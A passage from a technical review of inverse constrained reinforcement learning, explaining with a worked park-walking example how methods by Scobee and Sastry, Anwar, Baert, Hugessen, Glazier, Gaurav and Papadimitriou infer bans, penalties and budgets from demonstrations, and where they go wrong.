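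Any penalty above 1, such as the 1.1 in Liu and colleagues' example, explains the expert's choice there. But a penalty of $1 + m$ fails as soon as the longer path loses more than $m$ in value, and nothing in the demonstrations supports choosing a large $m$. Liu and colleagues therefore say that bans and penalties have different inductive biases, since a learned ban generalises independently of rewards and dynamics, while the effect of a learned penalty depends on both.

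Liu and colleagues also consider running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to obtain the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, then extracting the constraint $c$ from it. Training is more stable this way, but extracting $c$ requires the right multiplier, and finding that multiplier amounts to solving the constrained problem that this approach was meant to avoid. They doubt that this is easier than learning the constraint directly, but think it worth exploring.

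A ban's independence from the dynamics also has a drawback. Suppose the paths ice over and every step has a 10% chance of sending the walker to a random neighbouring cell. Any route that passes beside the lawn now carries some risk of ending up on it. If every route to the goal passes beside the lawn, no policy that reaches the goal can meet a budget of zero. A ban then rules out the trip, while a penalty still favours the route with the smaller risk.

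## Inferring forbidden states and actions when the task reward is known

Constraint inference, the most common way to choose between these explanations, fixes the reward and attributes any behaviour the reward doesn't explain to a rule. For the walker who crosses the lawn on one walk in four, this means assuming in advance that the walker values grass and pavement equally, so the whole penalty of 3.10 has to come from a rule.

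Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is often reasonable to assume the task reward is known, because most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things" and a designer can usually write down the "do this" part easily. For example, a driver's task of arriving quickly can be stated in one line, but the list of things a driver must not do on the way is long and mostly unwritten.

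Researchers in this area call the assumed reward the *nominal reward*. Scobee and Sastry take it either from a generic goal, such as reaching the destination as quickly as possible, or from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on behaviour that predates the rule.

### How a ban changes the probability of a path

Let $C$ be a set of forbidden state-action pairs. The maximum entropy model with those pairs removed is

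$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi')$$

where $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 0 for any path that contains a forbidden pair and 1 for other feasible paths. A ban gives the forbidden paths a probability of zero and shares out what they had among the remaining paths, in proportion to their weights.

In the park, with $\beta = 1$, the direct route has a weight of $e^6$, about 403, and the detour has a weight of $e^4$, about 55, so without a rule the detour has a probability of 0.12. Ten detours in a row then have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. A ban on the lawn removes the direct route's weight from $Z$. This leaves the detour as the only route (ignoring walks that double back), so ten detours in a row have a probability of 1.

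For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, none of which breaks the ban, the probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so the product is the same for every candidate ban and only $Z(C)$ can change. The best explanation is therefore the ban that removes the most weight from $Z(C)$ without ruling out any demonstration. This ban forbids what the unconstrained agent would most probably have done but the real agent never did.

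Scobee and Sastry treat all sets of constraints as equally probable beforehand, so the set with the highest likelihood is also the most probable one afterwards. The evidence in the park can also outweigh a sceptical prior. Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of the ban by 8.4, so ten detours would turn odds of a million to one against it into odds of about 1,700 to one in favour. But these odds compare the ban with only one alternative, a walker who has exactly the nominal reward and no rule. A strong dislike of grass would predict the ten detours almost as well, and the method leaves out this explanation.

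The likelihood does little to identify which cell is banned. The direct route passes through three cells between the start and the goal, and a ban on any of them would explain the detours. If walks may double back, a ban on the plain pavement next to the start fits slightly better than a ban on the lawn, because it also rules out walks that step onto that cell and turn round. To single out the lawn, an observer has to include grass among the candidate bans and exclude ordinary pavement.

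The problem is worse for an observer with no such list. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be the rule, the best fit always forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations, so the inferred rule allows only what someone has already done.

### Adding one ban at a time

Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by searching through simple bans, each covering a single state, action or feature, and by adding one at a time. Each round of the search has five steps:

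1. Compute how the noisy agent would behave with the nominal reward and the bans found so far.
2. For each candidate ban, compute the proportion of predicted paths that would break it at least once.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. Select the remaining candidate with the highest proportion, and compute how much closer it would bring the predicted paths to the demonstrated ones.
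5. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, add the ban and begin another round. Otherwise stop.

The standard algorithm counts every visit, so it had to be changed to match the "at least once" in step 2. It would have counted a walk that crosses the lawn twice as two walks, although banning the lawn removes only one. When a ban leaves a state with no permitted action, the search also forbids the actions that are certain to lead there, and repeats this until there are no more actions to forbid.

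For the comparison in step 4, Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a predicted distribution matches an observed one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_{\xi} P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)\,\log\frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)}{P(\xi \mid C)}$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow path $\xi$. In the park every demonstration is a detour, so without a ban the divergence is −ln 0.12, or about 2.13. Banning the direct route lowers it to zero. This drop is well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use, so the search adds the ban. No further ban can lower the divergence, so the search stops after the next round. A threshold on the likelihood would work less well, because the probability of a set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, even when the model fits each demonstration equally well.

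Finding the best combination of bans is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact algorithm. The greedy search comes with a guarantee instead. After $i$ rounds, its bans remove at least a fraction

$$1 - \Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best possible set of $i$ bans would remove. This comes to 100% for one ban, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee concerns how much predicted behaviour the bans rule out. It gives no assurance that the demonstrator was following them.

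Scobee and Sastry tested the search on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moved from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, in any of eight directions, and lost reward in proportion to the distance travelled. The true rules included a forbidden feature, forbidden actions and forbidden states. Using 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the search recovered rules of all three kinds, in that order. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

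They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten fresh samples for each setting. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations both produced more false bans. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules matched the demonstrations very closely but a large share of them were false, so a close fit to a small sample is poor evidence that the rules are right.

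A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The experimenters divided the floor into cells one foot square and derived the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The search found the obstacle in the middle of the room but left some of its cells unmarked, because the bans already found made those cells unlikely to be visited. It also forbade three cells of open floor. A lower threshold could have marked the rest of the obstacle, but it might also have forbidden more open floor.

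### A neural network in place of the list

The greedy search needs a finite list of candidates and a full model of how the world responds to each action. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extended it to continuous motion by dividing the motion into cells, and found that constraints inferred for a discretised pendulum transferred well to the continuous one. This approach becomes impractical when the state has many variables. One simulated robot tested by Anwar and colleagues has a state of 113 numbers, and even ten cells per number would give $10^{113}$ states.

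Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, the *feasibility function*, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. A value near 1 means that the pair is allowed, and a value near 0 means that it is forbidden. The feasibility of a path, $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$, is the product of the values along it, so one forbidden step is enough to rule out the whole path. With this product in place of $\mathbb{1}_C$, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations becomes

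$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta R(\xi_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\big] - \log \sum_{\xi} e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\zeta_\theta(\xi)$$

(with an integral in place of the last sum when states are continuous). Its gradient with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\big]$$

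where $\pi_\theta$ is the noisy agent that pursues the nominal reward under the current feasibility function. The first term raises feasibility along the demonstrated paths. The second lowers it along the paths that this simulated agent takes. Where both go equally often, the terms cancel, so feasibility falls only where the simulated agent goes more often than the demonstrator did.

Suppose that in the park only the feasibility $z$ of stepping onto the lawn is unknown. The direct route then has a weight of $z e^6$. If all the demonstrations are detours, the gradient with respect to $\ln z$ equals minus the predicted rate of crossing. This gradient is −0.88 at $z = 1$ and −0.27 at $z = 0.05$, so training pushes $z$ towards zero ever more slowly. In the likelihood, $z$ has the same effect as a penalty of $-\ln z$ for crossing, which is about 3 when $z = 0.05$. Until $z$ reaches zero, the network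 has therefore learned a finite penalty rather than a prohibition.

Training alternates between the agent and the network. The agent first learns to collect the nominal reward while keeping the expected infeasibility of its paths, $1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)$, below a very small limit. The limit must be above zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1, so no path would meet a limit of zero. The agent then generates sample paths, and the network takes several gradient steps. Retraining the agent after every step would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reweight the old samples to account for changes in the network, and stop updating the network once it differs too much from the version used to train the agent. An extra term rewards the network for outputs near 1, so that it forbids as little as possible.

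Liu and colleagues illustrate the same alternation on a small grid. The simulated agent first takes the shortest path to the goal. The expert took a different path, so the method forbids the region that only the agent entered. The agent then takes the next best path, the method forbids part of that too, and this repeats until the best path left is the expert's.

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on a small track and on two simulated robots, one shaped like half a cheetah and the other like an ant. Both robots can move backwards more easily than forwards, and the true rule forbade them to go more than three units back. Both the method and a baseline adapted from generative adversarial imitation learning reached the expert's level of performance. In the baseline, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, and the logarithm of its output is added to the known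 reward.

The two methods' results diverged when the experimenters transferred the constraints learned on the ant to two other robots, an ant with two legs disabled and a simple point robot with a different task, moving in a circle. Only robots trained with the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method reached expert performance. Robots trained with the imitation baseline's constraints never broke the true rule, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored it. Anwar and colleagues think the baseline had forbidden too many states. The original task would not have revealed this, because the expert had no use for the extra forbidden states.

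### When actions have random outcomes

Scobee and Sastry use the path formula, as do Anwar and colleagues. When outcomes are random, this formula is biased towards risk-seeking, so an observer who uses it can mistake ordinary caution for a rule.

Suppose a walker can take a safe route that always returns 4, or a shortcut that returns 6 half the time and −6 otherwise. The shortcut returns 0 on average, so a noisy walker who compares expected returns takes it on about 2% of walks. The path formula takes the exponential of each outcome before averaging, which gives the shortcut a weight of $\tfrac12 e^6 + \tfrac12 e^{-6}$, about 202, against 55 for the safe route. It therefore predicts the shortcut on 79% of walks. Under that prediction, ten safe walks in a row would have a probability of about 2 in 10 million, so the observer would wrongly infer that the shortcut is forbidden, when the walker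 avoided it because of its lower average return.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by using *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given the state it is in. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the discounted totals of a set of non-negative features along a path. Their agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\xi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H(\xi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi(\xi)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi(\xi)]$$

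where $H$ is the causal entropy. The agent pursues the known reward but may not accumulate more of any feature than the demonstrators did. (Baert and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, with a tolerance that they set to zero in their experiments, but their updates enforce it in this direction.) With a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each feature, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

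$Q$ includes the average over outcomes, so the agent weighs the risks before the exponential is applied. This gives the 2% in the example above.

The algorithm alternates between computing this policy and adjusting the multipliers. It raises a feature's multiplier when the agent accumulates that feature more often than the demonstrators, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the agent does so less often. Baert and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when the states and actions fit in a table and the policy adapts much faster than the multipliers. For larger problems they use neural networks for both the policy and the features. An earlier method based on causal entropy, by McPherson and colleagues in 2021, had a running time that grew with the cube of the number of states.

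Baert and colleagues tested the effect of randomness in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gave +1. The agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of following its chosen action, with a probability that they varied. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations, and results were averaged over five runs. As randomness increased, the causal method earned slightly less reward and broke slightly more rules. Two methods based on the path formula did about as well as the causal method at low levels of randomness but failed at higher ones. A version of the imitation baseline earned the most reward throughout but also broke the most rules.

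In deterministic robot simulations, the causal method learned to follow the rule completely in three of five tasks. In the swimmer task, it broke the rule on 0.2% of time steps. It did worst with an inverted pendulum, which earns more reward on the left, where the rule forbids it to go. It broke the rule on 11% of time steps in that task, so the reward sometimes still outweighed the learned penalty.

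### Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

Baert and colleagues concluded from the imitation baseline's violations that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for learning constraints. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They start from a formulation in which constraint inference solves three nested problems:

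$$\sup_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)$$

Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. The innermost problem is to find the best policy for a given cost and multiplier, the middle one is to adjust the multiplier, and the outermost one is to find the cost $c$ under which the expert $\pi_E$ compares best with that policy.

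Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is redundant if the set of possible costs contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. For example, a cost of 1 for stepping on the lawn with a multiplier of 3.10 has the same effect as a cost of 3.10 with no multiplier. A search over all costs will find the second version, so the middle problem is unnecessary and only the search for a function $c$ to subtract from a known reward remains. They also show that, when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, any solution to this ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem solves the constrained one. The redundancy proof does not cover networks like Anwar and colleagues' feasibility function, because their costs can never exceed 1 and so have multiples outside the set.

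Hugessen and colleagues made three changes to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They penalised the square of the learned cost along the expert's paths, which keeps the cost near zero wherever the expert went. They estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward is fixed during training while the learned cost keeps changing. They also periodically reset the last layer of a network so that the agent would not keep behaviour it had developed before the cost was learned. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

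They compared the modified method with a standard implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, with five runs per task. They measured the reward each robot earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. The modified method earned significantly more reward on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning without the three changes, with costs only clipped to a fixed range, also had significantly fewer violations on three of the four statistics. In a further test on the cheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. Both methods kept violations close to zero, and the modified method earned significantly more reward only at 20%.

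Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge most of the limitations of these results. Performance varied widely between runs. Their method also trained its agents with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one in the standard implementation. The constrained method performed poorly when they ran it with their own algorithm, so the comparison may partly reflect the choice of algorithm. They conclude that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can compete with the constrained procedure, but do not claim that it is always better. This is enough to undermine the general conclusion of Baert and colleagues, whose evidence came from one imitation baseline.

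The theorem also weakens the claim that constraint inference has learned a rule. Training the agent under a constraint does not guarantee that the learned function is a rule, because a procedure without constraints produces the same function. In both cases, the function gives the amount to subtract from the nominal reward to make the demonstrations optimal. To call it a rule, the observer has to assume that the nominal reward was complete and that the subtraction will still apply when the task changes.

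Hugessen and colleagues argue that nothing is lost on transfer, because an engineer can impose the learned function as a constraint in a new task and find a new multiplier there, but they report no experiment that does this. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, the imitation baseline appeared to do as well as the competing method until the constraints were moved to a different robot, so performance on the original task cannot show whether the learned function transfers.

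### When the assumed reward is wrong

Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with a cartoon of two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crosses the lower bridge, where a lion is waiting. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The simulator contains no lion, so the method infers that the lower bridge is forbidden. An agent that follows this inference will survive, although no rule prohibited crossing the lower bridge and the expert avoided it because of a danger that the nominal reward omits.

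The same thing happens when the assumed reward omits something the walker likes. Suppose a coffee stall opens on the upper path of the park, and passing it is worth 8 to the walker. The detour is now worth 12 and the direct route 6, so the walker takes the detour on 99.8% of walks. After seeing ten detours, an observer who assumes that the walker cares only about the goal and the number of steps will favour a ban on the direct route by 1.7 billion to one. After twenty detours, the odds are about 3 × 10¹⁸ to one. More demonstrations make the observer more certain of a rule that does not exist, because the observer interprets each one using the same incorrect reward.

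If the nominal reward includes something that the agent doesn't value, the greedy search forbids rewarding cells that the agent never visits. Suppose the stall is instead one step off the route, beside the start, and the observer assumes that coffee is worth 5. Stopping there adds two steps, for a net gain of 3, so the model predicts a stop on 95% of walks. This walker doesn't drink coffee and never stops. The search picks the candidate with the highest predicted chance of being reached, so it forbids the stall before anything on the direct route, which the model predicts on only 88% of walks. A delivery robot that followed this rule would not fetch coffee from the stall, even for someone who wanted it.

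These methods find a rule only where the nominal reward makes breaking it attractive, so they miss real rules against things the agent is not expected to want, as with the missed diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid. They infer rules most readily where the observer has overestimated how much the agent wants something.

Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward, so a reward with the right proportions can still mislead if its scale is wrong. A careless walker with $\beta = 0.1$ takes the detour on 45% of walks, so the probability of three detours in a row is 9%. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ calculates that probability as 0.2% and begins to suspect a rule.

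Anwar and colleagues make use of the same weakness on their small track. The designer wants the agent to go round clockwise and rewards it with 3 each time it moves onto a golden tile. Without a constraint, the agent steps back and forth on a single tile and collects more reward than it would by completing a lap. After learning from demonstrations of proper laps, it goes round as intended. The learned constraint corrects for a badly designed reward, which is useful if the aim is good driving. But it is misleading as an account of the demonstrator, since someone who simply wanted to complete laps would have produced the same demonstrations without following any rule.

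Even with the correct reward, an observer can wrongly infer that a state is forbidden when the agent avoids it for practical reasons. Suppose the only rule is not to hit a wall. A careful driver is never ten metres from the wall at 100 km/h, because braking could no longer prevent a collision. An observer may therefore learn that this combination of speed and distance is forbidden, and apply an unnecessary limit to a car with better brakes. In control theory, the states from which a forbidden state is unavoidable form a backward reachable tube. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) cites a 2025 article titled *Your learned constraint is secretly a backward reachable tube*.

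The best protection against errors in the reward is to learn the nominal reward from how people behave without the suspected rule, as Scobee and Sastry did with their volunteers. If the coffee stall was already there when people were free to cross the lawn, a reward learned from those walks would include the stall's appeal and predict the detour without any ban. If the stall opened on the day the sign went up, the observer would still attribute the whole change to the sign.

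## Inferring rules that can be broken at a price

Methods that infer bans, such as Scobee and Sastry's search, cannot represent a rule that people occasionally break. Many real rules have exceptions. For example, drivers who normally keep to the speed limit may exceed it on the way to a hospital. An observer can describe such behaviour with a soft constraint, which sets either a penalty for each violation or a limit on violations overall.

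### How a price and a budget differ

Suppose a walker who optimises perfectly is later on some days than on others, so the walker loses 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 points per step, with each value applying on a quarter of trips. The detour is two steps longer than the direct route, so crossing the lawn gains 1, 2, 4 or 6 points. If crossing has a price of 3 points, the walker crosses when the gain is 4 or 6, which is half the time. If the park instead allows crossing on a quarter of trips, the walker crosses only when the gain is 6.

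A new job can then make every trip more urgent or less urgent:

| Possible gains from crossing | Crossings at a price of 3 | Crossings with a budget of one trip in four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | None | One trip in four |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | Two trips in four | One trip in four |
| 2, 4, 8, 12 | Three trips in four | One trip in four |

The walker with the budget always saves the crossings for the most urgent trips and uses the whole allowance even when there is little to gain.

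### Learning a penalty for each feature

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, infer prices. They assume that the demonstrator maximises a known nominal reward minus a penalty, and that the penalty is a weighted sum of features $\phi$ of each move:

$$r_C(s,a,s') = r_N(s,a,s') - w \cdot \phi(s,a,s')$$

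The features include the cell, the action and properties such as the cell's colour, so one set of weights $w$ covers rules about places, moves and kinds of ground. The gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\phi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi(\xi)]$$

where $\pi_w$ is the noisy agent that optimises $r_C$. As in Anwar and colleagues' method, training penalises whatever the simulated agent does more often than the demonstrators did. For the noisy walker who crosses the lawn on one walk in four, the penalty on grass settles at 3.10. This is ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the known part of the reward held fixed, the approach that Hugessen and colleagues defended three years later.

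The features overlap, so when a demonstrator avoids a blue cell, the method can split the penalty between the colour and that particular cell. Only the penalty on the colour carries over to other grids.

Glazier and colleagues tested the method on 9-by-9 grids with 92 features: 81 cells, eight directions of movement and three colours (blue, green and none). The rewards were −4 for a straight step, about −5.7 for a diagonal step, −50 for each violation and 10 for reaching the goal. For the soft-constraint tests, they generated random grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six penalised cells, and placed the start and goal at least eight moves apart. In the versions with random outcomes, each action had a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move.

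With these penalties, an agent would take up to twelve extra straight steps to avoid one violation. The demonstrators therefore rarely had a good reason to break a rule deliberately, and many of the violations in the random grids were probably slips. The experiments show that the method tolerates imperfect compliance, but they provide less evidence about how it handles agents that break a rule because the benefit outweighs the penalty.

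To compare their penalties with bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty $x$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-\sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here $\sigma$ combines the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. They interpret $\zeta$ as the probability that a move is forbidden. A penalty of zero gives 0.27, a penalty of $\sigma$ gives 0.5, and a penalty of $1.4\sigma$ gives 0.6. Because the formula depends only on the size of the penalty relative to the spread of rewards, ten demonstrations give the same value as a thousand if they yield the same penalty. So $\zeta$ is better understood as a measure of severity than as a probability.

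On Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no randomness, the method inferred fewer false bans than the greedy search when there were few demonstrations, and about the same number when there were many. This comparison counted a penalty as a ban if $\zeta$ was at least 0.6. On the random grids, the method rarely inferred penalties that did not exist, and its errors fell as the number of demonstrations rose to 100.

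The 2021 paper also reports few missed penalties. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, by the same group, does not report missed penalties because no method could detect penalties on cells that no sensible route passes through. The missed diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid is a similar case.

The later paper also tests whether the learned penalties help in a new grid. The method learned from 50 demonstrations in one grid and then received 50 more from a second grid, which had its start, goal, colours and penalised cells in different places. Over 50 repetitions, starting with the penalties from the first grid led to faster learning, higher reward and a closer match to the new demonstrations than starting without any. Some of the advantage may come from having twice as much data.

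### Trading the rules off against the goal

An agent that optimises $r_C$ already weighs the penalties against the goal. Glazier and colleagues add a stage that lets a designer change how much the rules matter without learning new penalties. They compute one policy for the nominal reward alone and another for the nominal reward minus the penalties, then combine the two at every step.

They compare three ways of combining the goal-only policy with the rule-following one. The greedy method takes whichever action has the highest value under either policy. The weighted average mixes the two policies' action probabilities. The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which people's attention shifts between considerations as they decide. At each step of a simulated deliberation, the agent attends to one of the two policies, compares each action with the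 average of the others, and adds the difference to that action's running score. Past scores fade slightly, and similar actions lower one another's scores. When the deliberation ends, the agent takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose the goal-only policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule-following policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People often choose the middle option in such cases, as a compromise. Any weighted average of the two policies gives that option a probability of 1/3. The other two share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them must be at least as likely as the compromise. Glazier and colleagues use this example to prove that the psychological model can produce choice probabilities that no weighted average can.

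In 100 random grids, the agent using the psychological model took shorter routes, broke fewer rules and incurred lower penalties than the one using the weighted average. This held at every weighting Glazier and colleagues tried between the goal and the rules. The result supports the model as a way of controlling an agent, but does not show that people make the same trade-offs, because the demonstrations came from optimal policies computed for each grid. The researchers left experiments with human decision makers for later work.

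### Learning what a budget covers

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer constraints with a budget. They take the reward $r$ as known, fix the budget $b$ in advance and learn only the cost function $c$. Their procedure alternates between two problems:

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi} J^{\pi}(r) \;\text{ subject to }\; J^{\pi}(c) \le b$$

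$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c}\, \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J^{\pi}(c) \;\text{ subject to }\; J^{\pi_E}(c) \le b$$

Here $J^{\pi}(f)$ is the expected discounted total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies found so far. Solving the first problem gives the best policy that keeps within the current rule. Solving the second makes the lowest cost among the policies in $\Pi$ as high as possible, while keeping the expert's cost within the budget.

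In the park, the procedure begins with no costs, so the simulated agent always crosses the lawn. The expert crosses on one walk in four. With a budget of 0.25, the cost of crossing can rise to 1 without putting the expert over budget. The next agent can then cross on at most one walk in four, which matches the expert's rate.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with an agent that behaves like the expert, provided that there are finitely many policies, rewards are non-negative, and no other policy earns exactly what the expert earns. A key step in the proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, which amounts to a rule against earning more than the expert. The walker with the budget earns 4.5 on average, so "earn no more than 4.5 per walk" would explain its behaviour just as well as the limit on crossing does. The proof therefore guarantees that the agent will behave like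 the expert, but not that the procedure will find the rule the expert follows.

The practical version averages over all earlier agents instead of searching for the one with the lowest cost, so it loses the guarantee. It gives more weight to paths the expert is unlikely to take, because raising the cost of paths the expert also takes would conflict with the limit on the expert's own cost.

Fixing the budget in advance does no harm if costs can take any value, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the rule unchanged. But the neural network that Gaurav and colleagues use for $c$ only outputs values between 0 and 1. If an observer of the lawn sets the budget at 0.5 instead of 0.25, crossing must cost 2 to produce the same behaviour. The network can assign at most 1 to the lawn, so it has to put the rest on neighbouring pavement. In the paper's grids, higher budgets likewise led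 the method to mark more cells as costly and increased its error. The choice of budget is therefore a substantive assumption about the rule.

Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with an imitation baseline and with Anwar and colleagues' method for hard constraints. They tested the methods on two 7-by-7 grids, two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole, and two simulated robots that had to stay above a certain position. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and learned constraint, averaged over five runs.

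| Task | Imitation baseline | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart must stay to the right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart must stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Their method had the lowest error in every task, although they note that Anwar and colleagues' method might have done better with more tuning. Their method also matched the expert's movements most closely in five of the six tasks. On the half-cheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method matched them more closely on average, even though its constraint error was seven times as large. However, the closeness of that match varied widely between runs.

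Some of these tasks don't involve a rule that an agent would choose to break. In the grids, each forbidden cell had a cost of 1, and the budget was set at 0.99 to rule out any visit. In the cart tasks, the budget was large because the cart could start in the forbidden region and needed time to leave.

In Grid A, the constraint error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when actions had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the drop to the wider range of states that the agents visited. With a 50% chance, the error rose back to 0.08 and the learned behaviour moved further from the expert's.

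They also applied the method to recordings of German motorway traffic, where nobody knows the true constraint. From about 100 trajectories, it learned that the gap to the car in front should grow with speed, from 60–80 metres at 72 km/h to 125–150 metres at 144 km/h. From about 1,000 lane changes with no other vehicles nearby, it learned that a car far from its target lane should not move away from it. The gap constraint could reflect a rule about safe distances or a fear of crashing. The lane-change constraint looks more like part of the task, since a driver who wants to reach a lane will steer towards it without any rule.

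### Rules of different severity

If an agent always keeps a rule, an observer can infer only a lower limit on the penalty for breaking it. To learn how serious a violation is, the observer needs examples of violations and some judgement of how bad they were. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. They treat the multiplier of a constrained problem as the average penalty for a violation, so constraint inference becomes a search for penalties.

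Each feature has a weight for the size of its penalty and a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint at all. Let $\bar R(\xi)$ be the average reward per step on a path, including penalties. The probability that a person prefers path $\xi_i$, from a better group, to path $\xi_j$ is

$$P(\xi_i \succ \xi_j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar R(\xi_i) - m}}{e^{\beta \bar R(\xi_i) - m} + e^{\beta \bar R(\xi_j)}}$$

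Without the margin $m$, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. A ranking alone shows that walking through a flower bed is worse than crossing the lawn, but not how much worse. A positive margin reduces the score of the better path, so the learned penalties must differ more between groups to fit the same ranking. The person gives the rough relative sizes of the gaps between groups, and the method adjusts the margins until the learned rewards match them.

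The algorithm proposes random changes to the penalties and tends to keep those that explain the rankings better. It can score each proposal on the existing demonstrations without training a new agent.

In one test, a simulated point moved towards a target past two restricted regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown supplied 60 demonstrations in each of three groups. With no margins, the method found both restricted regions but underestimated the more severe penalty. Its estimates improved considerably when they specified that the gap between bad and very bad paths was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. A version without the yes-or-no variables also assigned penalties to features that should have had none.

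They then compared the method with Gaurav and colleagues' on two robots that incurred a penalty beyond a certain position. For the half-cheetah, the mean squared error in the location of that boundary was 0.07 with the new method and 69.74 with Gaurav and colleagues'. For the ant, the errors were 0.20 and 103.37. Gaurav and colleagues' method placed the boundary near the robots' starting point, about 8 units from the true one for the half-cheetah and 10 for the ant. The new method was also six to seven times faster.

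However, the two methods received different data. Papadimitriou and Brown's received 100 demonstrations labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while Gaurav and colleagues' received 200 good ones, some of which broke the rule. The result is strong evidence that labelled violations help, and weaker evidence that the algorithm itself is better. The labels also don't show the reason for a judgement, since a person may rank a walk across the grass low because it breaks a rule or because they dislike muddy shoes.

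### A given goal and a learned reward for norms

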